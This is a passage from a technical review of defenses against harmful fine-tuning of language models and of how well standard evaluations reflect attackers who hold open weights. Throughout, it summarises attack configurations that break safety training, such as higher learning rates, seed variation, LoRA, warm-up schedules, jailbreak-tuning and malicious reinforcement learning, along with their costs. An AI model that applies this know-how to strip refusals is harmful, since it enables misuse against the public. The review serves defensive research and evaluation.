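Nguyen and colleagues point out that this result protects less than it appears to, because it only limits how slow training could be at worst, and actual training may be much faster. BECON therefore also makes the harmful loss flat around the released weights, using a penalty much like Booster's. In the hosted test at p = 0.2, the curvature part alone reduced the harmful score from 23.9 to 20.1, the flatness part alone to 10.4, and the two together to 3.7.

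An attacker could use an optimizer that corrects for curvature. Newton's method divides the step in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it descends a narrow valley almost as easily as a round bowl. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, suggest it as a test for defenses whose guarantees assume ordinary gradient methods. Exact Newton steps require too much computation for a large language model, but some approximations require less. Sophia, an optimizer that uses one, inspired BECON's way of estimating curvature. The recipe uses only AdamW, so it doesn't test this kind of attack.

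The schedule gives an attacker even more room. Nguyen and colleagues derive a floor below which the harmful loss cannot fall after a given amount of training. For plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, with a small enough learning rate η, it is

L_{t+1} − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{t+1} (L₀ − L*) − (η/2)(1 − σ_min η/2) Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)^{t−i} ‖∇Lᵢ‖²

Here Lₜ is the harmful loss after t steps, L* is its lowest possible value and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient at step i. The first term on the right shrinks with every step, and the amount subtracted from it grows with the learning rate and the size of the gradients. The attacker can therefore lower the floor by training for more steps or at a higher learning rate.

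BECON's scores followed the same pattern. When the model was trained only on harmful data, its harmful score was 1.0 at a learning rate of 1e-5, the recipe's usual rate, but 34.3 at 5e-5 and 47.9 at 1e-4. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

The attacker's goal also changes after release. In the threat model of Akram and colleagues, the customer's attack succeeds because the model still does its stated task well, which hides the loss of safety. A fraudster who has downloaded a model has no need to hide that loss. *A Few Steps Further* describes the open-weight attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. The fraudster may also want only one kind of harmful answer, so a low average across many kinds would provide little reassurance.

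The attacker's need for a capable model is the only point in this comparison that favors the defender. An attack fails if the learning rate is so high that the model writes gibberish, no matter how many of the answers the classifier flags as harmful. An open-weight test therefore has to measure general capability as well as harmfulness.

### Why failures carry over and successes do not

Let R be the few configurations a paper tests under the recipe, S all the configurations a hosted service permits, and O all those available to someone with the weights. Let U(w, c) be the general capability of the model after training. A security claim about an open-weight model then has the form

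max H(w, c) ≤ φ, over all c in O for which U(w, c) ≥ u

where φ is the highest acceptable harmful score and u is the least capability that would make the model useful to an attacker.

A person with the weights can do nearly anything a customer can do through the service, and much else, so R lies within S and S lies within O. Enlarging a set can raise its maximum but can't lower it. If an alignment-stage defense fails under the recipe and the model is still capable, it also fails to protect open weights, because the attacker can repeat the same run. If the defense succeeds under the recipe, the maximum over O may still be far higher. A defense that withstood every configuration in O would also withstand everything a customer could do.

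Hossain and colleagues devised a practical test of this kind of claim in TamperBench. For each attack on each model, they ran 40 trials with different hyperparameters and kept the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 percent. They reported the most harmful result across all the attacks. This search can miss a stronger attack, so it gives a lower bound on the true maximum, though a much closer one than a single fixed run would give.

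A hosted service can sometimes run fine-tuning configurations that an attacker who downloads the weights can't. The provider may have hardware that the attacker can't afford, which matters little for a 7-billion-parameter research model but could matter for a very large one. It may also train with private data or private graders (programs that score the model's answers in reinforcement fine-tuning). The attacker might be unable to reproduce a failure that depended on any of these.

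The comparison also assumes that the provider and the downloader start from the same weights. If a company hosts one model and releases a smaller or differently trained one, it needs a new test even to conclude that a defense that fails on one also fails on the other. The argument doesn't cover a customer who wants to get the provider into trouble, because that attack succeeds only if the harmful answers come from the provider's server.

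### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical alignment-stage defense keeps a model's harmful score within the acceptable limit until the model has trained on the equivalent of 500 full batches of harmful data. Over the 4,000 steps of its SST2 run, the recipe presents harmful examples 2,000 times. In batches of five, that is the equivalent of 400 full batches, so the defense passes.

A fraudster downloads the model and trains it on harmful data alone, with the same batch size and learning rate. Every batch contains only harmful examples, and the model exceeds the limit at step 500, an eighth of the steps in the recipe. The defense kept the score low under the recipe and acts through the weights alone, but it doesn't protect the released model. This one consistent case shows that the conclusion doesn't follow without the premise about configurations.

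The result was also close. With 125 harmful examples in the file instead of 100, the recipe would have produced exactly 500 full batches, and the defense would have reached its limit there too. Readers of a paper that reported only the result at p = 0.1 would not know this.

This simplified example assumes that every harmful training example does equal damage, whatever else is in the batch and whenever it appears. It leaves out the rise and fall of the learning rate. It also assumes that the defense fails at a definite point and that the fraudster's model is still capable at step 500.

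It also assumes that benign examples neither repair the damage nor add to it. If they repair some of it, the recipe is an even weaker attack than the count suggests. If they add to it, the recipe is stronger, and the defense might have failed there as well. Booster's results on files of different sizes suggest that the added steps can matter. The example therefore can't be used to predict when a real defense will fail.

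### Immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues had proposed requirements for a defense of released weights in February 2024, the month in which Vaccine appeared. They start from what the attacker can afford. The attacker has enough harmful data and enough computing power to fine-tune a model, but not enough to train one from scratch. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, and the highest acceptable value, φ. A model is "immunized" if it meets these conditions:

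- **Resistance.** Strong resistance means that f stays at or below φ however many steps the attacker trains for. Weak resistance means that it stays there until the attacker has used up the budget.
- **Stability.** Before any attack, the immunized model does harmless tasks about as well as the original model.
- **Generalization.** The resistance extends to harmful data that the defender didn't have. The new data may be of the same kind (in-domain) or of a different kind (cross-domain), as when a defender trains against toxic text and the attacker uses harmful questions and answers.
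- **Trainability.** The model can learn harmless tasks about as well as the original, in a similar number of steps.

Trainability is optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected from harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues recommend it anyway because people with harmless purposes would otherwise have a reason to break the defense. Strong resistance may be impossible. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is therefore to make doing so burdensome.

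In their survey, Huang and colleagues call the provider's two goals resistance and stability, but they use these terms differently from Rosati and colleagues. Their definition of resistance allows for a file that is mostly benign, and their definition of stability is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call trainability.

The standard recipe measures the provider's versions of these conditions. Its harmful score shows whether the model resisted one amount of training, whereas weak resistance is about how much training it takes before the model stops resisting. When the attack data comes from the same collection as the defender's data, the recipe tests in-domain generalization at most. Neither of its scores measures how capable the model is before fine-tuning.

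Nguyen and colleagues included that measurement in BECON's open-weight test. Accuracy on MMLU, another test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 45.7 to 45.1 percent. It fell from 76.3 to 71.7 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and from 59.0 to 55.3 percent on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The model could still learn SST2 and AGNEWS well, but its accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning was 16.0 percent, compared with 18.2 percent without the defense. A developer might accept these losses if the protection lasted, but they are large for a defense that provides only a modest delay.

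Rosati and colleagues recommend setting φ to the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A looser standard would require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but they don't think meeting it should count as a defense. Papers that use the recipe mostly rely on the looser standard, as when Huang and colleagues compare Booster with ordinary alignment. A provider may reasonably care about that improvement. But if one training run leaves the model with a low harmfulness score, a fraudster who has the weights can try a longer one.

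The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it leaves out attacks that use reinforcement learning or edit the model directly. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can impair safety, including pruning a model, merging it with another model and reducing its numerical precision. A model could meet all the immunization conditions and still be vulnerable to these attacks and changes.

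### Safes rated for fifteen minutes

A defense with known limits can still support an exact claim. In their durability paper, Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings of residential safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, and buyers can decide whether that protection is enough.

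A similar rating for a model might be that its harmful score stays below 10 through 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on up to 5,000 harmful examples, at any learning rate up to 1e-4, with or without LoRA. Testers would have to search that whole range to justify the rating. Qi and colleagues recommend repeating attacks with different random seeds and designing some attacks with knowledge of how the defense works.

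The recipe's results could also support a rating that applies to a single tool used for a fixed time. Such a rating would be useful to a provider, who decides which tools customers get. After the weights are released, the defender can still publish the rating but can't enforce its conditions.

The comparison with safes also makes the defender's position look somewhat better than it is. A safe that resists for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police, but nobody interrupts an attacker who is training a model at home. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas one person who breaks a model's safeguards can share the result with everyone else.

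### What the recipe might still tell us about open weights

Even if a good score doesn't show that a released model is secure, the recipe might still rank defenses correctly, so that the best defense on a hosted service is also the best one for open weights. To check this, researchers would have to test the same defended models under the recipe and under a wide search of attack configurations, then compare the two rankings.

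The hosted ranking does not carry over to open weights if it includes methods that need a provider. In BECON's hosted test on GSM8K at p = 0.2, Lisa's harmful score was 5.9 and Booster's was 9.1, but someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them without Lisa. Rankings of alignment-stage defenses can also change with the training schedule. The table gives the harmful scores that Nguyen and colleagues report for two such defenses after training on harmful data alone.

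| Epochs of harmful training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

BECON is much safer after 5 or 10 epochs, RepNoise is safer after 20 or 50, and neither provides much safety after 75. Which defense looks better therefore depends on whether the test stops at 10 epochs or 20. These results come from one model and from the developers of one of the defenses, so they show that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

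A defense that passes the recipe might also make attacks take more work, since a model that learns harmful answers more slowly should take longer to break. Qi and colleagues accept that some defenses may be valuable in this way even if they don't improve worst-case security. But the recipe fixes the amount of training and measures the harm, so it can't show how much more work an attack would take. To estimate that, researchers would need to fix a level of harm and capability, then find the least work needed to reach it with and without the defense, counting computing time, failed attempts and data collection.

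Researchers would then have to compare the result with what attackers can pay. In 2023, an attack on Llama 2 took five training steps. A defense that forced attackers to take 5,000 would multiply the work by a thousand, but Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If one of these does what the fraudster wants, the fraudster can download it instead of paying for an attack. Raising the cost of an attack therefore protects best when the harmful use is so specialized that each attacker has to fine-tune their own model.

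The recipe is best justified as a first screen. If a defense fails it while the model remains capable, the defense would also fail against someone with the weights, so researchers can reject its security claim without further tests. But to judge the recipe as a screen, they would need to know how many weak defenses it catches and whether a test that needs fewer resources would catch more. Casper and colleagues write that there is no general understanding yet of which attack configurations a safety test needs and which are redundant.

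For open weights, a run on purely harmful data at a few learning rates looks like a better screen. It needs no benign dataset and can be shorter. In the invented example, 500 steps of it exposed a weakness that 4,000 steps of the recipe missed. The recipe's benign task would still be useful for checking whether honest users can train the defended model.

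## Tests in which the evaluator took the attacker's controls

A few researchers have tested defenses as an attacker would, choosing the data and the training settings themselves. Hossain and colleagues did this with defenses developed under the standard recipe, including Booster, so their results are direct evidence of whether success in the hosted setting carries over to open weights. Other researchers tested defenses that were designed for open weights from the start. Those results are only indirect evidence about the recipe, but they show how hard released models are to protect and how much a defense's score can depend on small choices by the evaluator.

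It also matters which of the attacker's choices made the defense fail. If a defense fails at high learning rates, the provider can keep the rate low, but it has less control over what customers upload. A test that changes the data, the schedule and the number of steps together can show that a defense fails without showing which change caused the failure.

### A search in place of a single run

For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. Of the nine attacks, six fine-tuned the model on harmful data and two on harmless text from books. The ninth needed no training because it changed the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of the model's weights.

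In the 40 trials for each model and fine-tuning attack, the learning rate ranged from a tenth to a hundred times the recipe's usual 1e-5. The trials also differed in number of steps, schedule and prompt format. A trial counted only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its MMLU-Pro score.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so a confused answer gets a low score. These scores are not interchangeable with the recipe's harmful score, which counts every unsafe answer equally.

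For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller experiment with 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83, so the larger model was no harder to attack.

These scores are absolute levels of harm, and some models started high. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, so its final 0.90 partly reflects weak safety training. The limit on capability loss also affected the results. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by training all the weights scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59.

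The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker adds such wording to the training examples so that the model learns to comply when it appears. The original experiments with the method made only 2 percent of the training file harmful, as a customer might to get past a provider's filter. Hossain and colleagues made the whole file harmful to represent an attacker who has the model's weights.

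That change shows how an attack designed for a hosted service can understate the risk to open weights. But Hossain and colleagues didn't also run the 2 percent version of jailbreak-tuning, so they can't say how much the increase to 100 percent added.

Other comparisons in the benchmark do isolate a single choice. The jailbreak-tuning attacks used LoRA and drew on the same collection of harmful examples and range of settings as the plain LoRA attack. The best of them averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.81 for plain LoRA, so the added wording helped a little. Training all the weights averaged 0.82, so the choice between LoRA and full training hardly mattered. Harmful data mattered much more. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the malicious attacks averaged 0.85, while fine-tuning on text from books, with a search over the same settings, averaged 0.35.

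Hossain and colleagues also tested the choice of optimizer separately, on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 64 harmful examples and AdamW, the best trials scored about 0.63. Allowing two other optimizers didn't produce a stronger attack, and the best trials still used AdamW. Using 3,000 examples raised the best scores to about 0.7.

This experiment provides some support for the recipe's use of AdamW, at least on a model with ordinary safety training. It provides little evidence about a defense such as BECON, which reshapes the harmful loss to slow down ordinary gradient methods, because the model tested had no such defense for another optimizer to get around.

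### Booster and T-Vaccine against the search

Hossain and colleagues then wrote or adapted code for seven alignment-stage defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This produced 21 models in addition to the 21 above. They mostly used the settings each defense's developers recommended, and attacked the models with the same searches.

The seven include Booster and T-Vaccine (Targeted Vaccine), which perturbs only the layers that matter most for safety. The benchmark doesn't include results for the original Vaccine.

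Booster made almost no difference on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, where its average score across the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Under the recipe, it had reduced the harmful score on SST2 from 33.7 to 8.3.

T-Vaccine's result is harder to interpret because the defense badly damaged the Llama models before any attack. Their MMLU-Pro scores fell from around 40 percent to between 7 and 9 percent, no better than guessing among ten options. The defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct often copied an example from the prompt, stopped before giving an answer, or refused a harmless question. Even so, the Llama models' average harmfulness after malicious attacks was at least 0.70.

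A fraudster might not want a model in that state, and a developer wouldn't want to release it. A 10 percent limit on further loss of capability means little when the model already performs at chance. Hossain and colleagues note that T-Vaccine's developers measured capability only after fine-tuning on a customer's task, which wouldn't necessarily reveal this kind of damage.

Faulty copies of the defenses could also explain these failures, so Hossain and colleagues checked their code against earlier results. When they ran T-Vaccine on Llama-2-7B with the recipe's 10 percent harmful data, the harmful score was 7 and fine-tune accuracy was 91.2 percent. T-Vaccine's developers had reported 14.97 and 92.4 percent. Hossain and colleagues' version of Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03.

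The code therefore worked in tests close to the original ones and failed against the search. But the checks used Llama-2-7B, while the search used newer models that the developers' recommended settings may not have suited. These results can't separate the effect of a stronger attack from that of a different model.

### The same defended models under two attacks

Another experiment in the benchmark comes closer to separating them. Hossain and colleagues noted that several of the developers had weaker attackers in mind, so they created a weaker version of the LoRA attack, with only 2 percent harmful data and at most 64 steps. They searched for the most damaging attack within these limits, then tuned the settings of two defenses to withstand it.

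The defenses were Booster and TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR that simulates one step of harmful training instead of 64. After the tuning, Hossain and colleagues ran new searches with both the weakened and full-strength attacks.

The tuned defenses did better against the weakened attack, though the improvement varied by model. Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR-V reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

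The tuned Booster version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 after one attack and at least 0.82 after the other. Both tests used the same defended weights and grader, and the developers' old settings can't explain the difference because the defense had been tuned for this model. This is the most direct evidence so far that a defense can work well against a small share of harmful data and still offer almost no protection to a released model.

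The experiment doesn't show which change broke the defense. The share of harmful data rose at the same time as the limit on steps was lifted, and each search could select a different learning rate. To separate these effects, someone would have to train on purely harmful data for 64 steps, and on the 2 percent mixture for many more steps.

The weakened attack is also much milder than the standard recipe. With batches of 16, it presents about 1,000 examples, about 20 of them harmful, while Vaccine's run on SST2 presents harmful examples 2,000 times. A fully matched comparison would test the same defended model with both the standard recipe and the search.

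Booster would also leave a publisher with a less capable model even if nobody attacked it. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 points with the original settings and by 8 with tuned settings.

### RepNoise and TAR

The RepNoise and TAR teams made claims about open weights, so the evidence against these two defenses doesn't depend on extending results from the hosted setting. Both teams stated the kind of attacker they had in mind. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published new tests of both defenses, using models the teams had released. Like the original teams, they tested only fine-tuning attacks.

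A team led by Domenic Rosati, the first author of the immunization conditions paper, developed RepNoise, a defense that tries to turn the model's representations of harmful text into noise. The team reported that the model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They tested a small range of learning rates and acknowledged that high ones could break the defense.

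Qi and colleagues began by repeating the published test with the same model, code, data and settings. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always used the most likely next token when the model answered, so every run gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

The published result fell within the range of the five runs. But at the two higher of the three learning rates tested, the most successful attack run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. Only the order of the examples changed, so the test isolates the effect of that order unusually well.

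An attacker can use this variation by training several times and keeping the best result. If a single run had a 30 percent chance of breaking a defense, five independent runs would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over three seeds for Antibody, which is a sensible way for a provider to compare defenses, but an attacker would keep the most harmful of the three models.

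Next, Qi and colleagues replaced RepNoise's custom training program with a widely used one from the company Hugging Face. The attack then succeeded more consistently, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The two programs differed in several small ways, including which tokens counted toward the loss, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

TAR's developers mainly wanted to keep a model from producing knowledge useful for building weapons. The method first scrambles the model's representations of text on the forbidden subject. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the scrambling survives them. The developers claimed that the method resists attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

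Qi and colleagues tested the version of TAR that restricts biological knowledge. They measured its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The defended model scored about that before any attack. The table gives the results of changing different parts of the attack. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the length TAR's developers said it could withstand.

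| What changed | What stayed the same | Result for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, over five runs | Three of the developers' own attack configurations | The best run in each configuration scored above 60 percent; the developers had reported two failures and one score of about 45 percent |
| LoRA instead of training all the weights | Data, optimizer, schedule, learning rate and steps | LoRA largely broke the defense, as the developers had also found |
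| A longer warm-up, followed by a gradually falling learning rate | Data, optimizer, highest learning rate and steps | An attack that had sometimes failed became consistently successful |
| Data that TAR was trained to preserve, instead of data it was trained to suppress | Optimizer, schedule, learning rate and steps | Accuracy still largely recovered |
| Hugging Face's training program | The listed settings of each attack | Attacks were generally more stable and successful |

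The comparisons of LoRA with full training and of one dataset with another each change a single choice. The new schedule changes two, the warm-up and the later decay. Qi and colleagues looked at the training curves to find out why the new schedule helped. In the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps damaged the model so badly that it didn't recover the forbidden knowledge, and that a gentler start avoided the damage.

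If this is right, TAR's apparent resistance came largely from instability in the first few steps. The standard recipe, as Vaccine's developers used it, already warms up the learning rate and then gradually decays it, so in this one respect it would have been a harder test for TAR than some that TAR's own developers ran. A fixed configuration isn't always a weak test, but evaluators can't know which defenses it will expose until they try other configurations.

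Qi and colleagues argue that training on unrelated material couldn't restore knowledge a model had really lost. Yet TAR's model recovered its accuracy after training on text that was supposed to be safe to keep, and 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. Both defenses seem to have made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

### The dispute over these failures

Researchers have disagreed about how much such failures matter. Huang and colleagues called earlier breaks of RepNoise and TAR "corner" cases, but it is hard to describe shuffled training data or LoRA that way, because both are ordinary practice.

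TAR's developers also released a second version of their model while Qi and colleagues were studying the first. In the first version, adding the standard chat formatting had raised accuracy on the biology questions from about 25 percent to over 45 percent, without any training. The developers explained that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, so they had trained the first version to keep some of what it should have suppressed.

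Chat formatting no longer had this effect on the corrected model. At the developers' request, Qi and colleagues used that model for their main results, including those in the table, and the fine-tuning attacks still worked on it.

The corrected model also often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. Its accuracy on the GSM8K math problems was 4.8 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It even answered other harmful questions more often, with the rate of harmful answers on one set of harmful instructions rising from 4.3 to 18.8 percent.

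Hossain and colleagues later found that the version of TAR meant to preserve refusals also lost capability in exchange for protection. After malicious attacks, the developers' released model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model, and its worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45 percent. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more flexible grader raised the score only to 24 percent.

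TAR therefore provided some resistance in that test. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. Resistance with such a loss of ability isn't much use to a developer who wants people to adopt the model.

### Removing knowledge before training

RepNoise, TAR and Booster all try to change a model that has already been pre-trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the model from ever learning certain material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the pre-training documents.

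The researchers designed their tests with open weights in mind. The main attack fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter was meant to remove. It ran for about 10,000 steps, twice with LoRA and twice with full training. They also tried mixing harmless text into the attack data, but this didn't make the attack stronger, so they left it out of their main tests.

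The filtered models resisted this attack through all 10,000 steps. Models that relied on circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts internal activity associated with harmful material, lost their protection much sooner. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the forbidden subject. This is what we would expect from Qi and colleagues' argument if the knowledge really was missing.

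The design isolates the effect of filtering fairly well, since the models had the same architecture and trained on the same number of tokens. It also provides strong evidence about attack length, but weaker evidence about the learning rate, because the main attack used only one. O'Brien and colleagues report the mean of the four runs with a measure of their spread, rather than the most successful run. Their test is much longer than TamperBench's, which stopped at 1,024 steps, but it covers fewer settings.

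The attacker can also supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense they tested withstood the passage combined with fine-tuning. They suggest that a model gives limited help when the user could have found the same passage without it. That seems right for simple facts, though a model that can explain a difficult passage might still be useful.

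Filtering is unlikely to stop a fraudster because phishing messages and honest emails take the same knowledge to write, so a developer can't remove one ability and keep the other. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering seems to work for whole areas of science or engineering but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. The standard recipe mainly measures this willingness, so success at removing specialist knowledge doesn't show that a defense can make refusals last.

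### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers expected the model's refusals to fail and wanted to know how capable an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

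Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker used reinforcement learning, whereas the standard recipe includes only supervised fine-tuning. They briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity and found it "minimally effective" at increasing the model's abilities.

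A short extra stage of training that rewarded compliance brought the refusal rate close to zero. It took little tuning and did not reduce general capability. On one biology test, the released model scored zero only because it refused to answer. After the full malicious training, it scored higher than the human experts on the same test.

The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In biology, it did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, on one internal test and worse on the others. Compared with other open models of the time, gpt-oss offered at most a small increase in biological capability. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

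OpenAI didn't fine-tune the competing open models in the same way, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could do with them. This bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it may have been. But OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, and the comparison dates from 2025.

Wallace and colleagues also made a version of the model with the refusals removed but no extra training in biology. Comparing it with the fully trained version helps separate willingness from ability. The biology training combined new data, web browsing and reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much each contributed. That may not matter for the company's decision about release, which required an estimate of the total risk, but someone trying to improve a defense would need to know the cause.

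OpenAI had also filtered the pre-training data, roughly halving the amount of biology text in several datasets. This seemed to have little effect. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that hadn't had the same reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant text from a much smaller model, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. But it suggests that knowing only that a developer filtered its data reveals little about how well the weights will resist an attack.

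### How rare these tests are, and what an attack costs

Developers seldom report testing of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025, one from each organization. Only OpenAI reported tests in which someone tampered with the model. None of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some may have done such work without publishing it, and the sample doesn't cover anything reported since.

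Defenses also tend to do worse in independent tests than in their developers' own tests. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by outsiders the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps. This estimate covers training methods such as TAR and RepNoise. The 10,000-step result for filtering is much better, but the people who built the filter ran that test, so the result still needs an outside test.

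The number of steps is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. The main attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two powerful GPUs, much longer than the minutes that Casper and colleagues thought thousands of steps might need. Even if 17 hours covers only a single run, that run would cost about $100, assuming GPUs rent for $3 per GPU-hour. Repeating it 40 times to find better settings would cost about $4,000. That might deter a casual fraudster, but it is a tiny fraction of the budget that OpenAI assumed for a serious attacker.

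## Ordinary developers who fine-tune open weights

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model probably aren't trying to break it. A travel agency, for example, wants a model that answers customers in its house style, and doesn't want it to explain how to forge a passport. A publisher of open weights could make the modest claim that a developer with no harmful intent who trains the model on an ordinary task won't accidentally remove its safety alignment. The standard recipe suits this claim about average-case safety much better than it suits claims about attackers.

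The agency has a benign task, but its file may contain a few bad examples that nobody noticed. It will probably start with common training settings and has no reason to search for damaging ones. It also cares about accuracy on its own task, which the recipe measures but a fraudster would ignore.

The recipe's default harmful ratio of 10 percent is high for an honest mistake. If six of the agency's 600 exchanges were harmful, the ratio would be 1 percent. In Vaccine's experiments on SST2, a file with 1 percent harmful data gave a harmful score of 49.8 after ordinary alignment, compared with 48.6 for a clean file. With Vaccine, the scores were 42.2 and 42.4. The harmful examples made almost no difference at that ratio. For most honest developers, the main question is how benign data alone affects the model.

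### Evidence that benign training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues tested this in their 2023 attack study by training models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with full answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images. Each run lasted one epoch. For Llama 2, they used the officially recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 2e-5. The table gives the percentage of harmful test prompts for which the model's response received the worst grade.

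| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |

These increases are much smaller than those from openly harmful data, but they came from following the instructions. The damage was also uneven, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst-affected categories. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 22.1 percent, four times its original level.

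Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the GSM8K math problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on seven tasks, including math, medical questions, code and translation. Each run was one epoch of LoRA on roughly 7,000 to 10,000 examples. At a learning rate of 2e-4, the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct models gave unsafe answers to an average of 20.2 percent of harmful prompts. The rate ranged from 14.0 percent after training on translation to 31.0 percent after GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 19.1 percent and Mistral-7B-Instruct 78.8 percent.

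Mistral was poorly aligned even before fine-tuning. On one of the three sets of harmful prompts, it gave unsafe answers 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.75 percent for Llama and 9.5 percent for Qwen. The averages after fine-tuning cover all three sets, so subtracting these starting figures from them wouldn't give the actual rise in unsafe answers.

### Evidence that it often does not

In a footnote to their Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues report that benign data alone could not efficiently break alignment with any of the three datasets they simulated, or with files of different sizes. In an appendix, they dispute Qi and colleagues' finding of consistent damage. They propose the weaker claim that benign fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a model less safe and that the outcome depends on the model and the dataset.

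The weaker statement is reasonable, but the appendix supports it with an odd experiment. Huang and colleagues trained the pre-trained Llama2-7B, which had no safety alignment, on clean SST2 data. Its harmful score fell from 72.6 to about 34. When asked how to make counterfeit money, the model replied "counterfeit", which the classifier labeled harmless. Huang and colleagues explain that the model hadn't learned to give complete answers because every answer in SST2 is a single word. An experiment on an unaligned model can't show whether an aligned one would keep refusing harmful requests.

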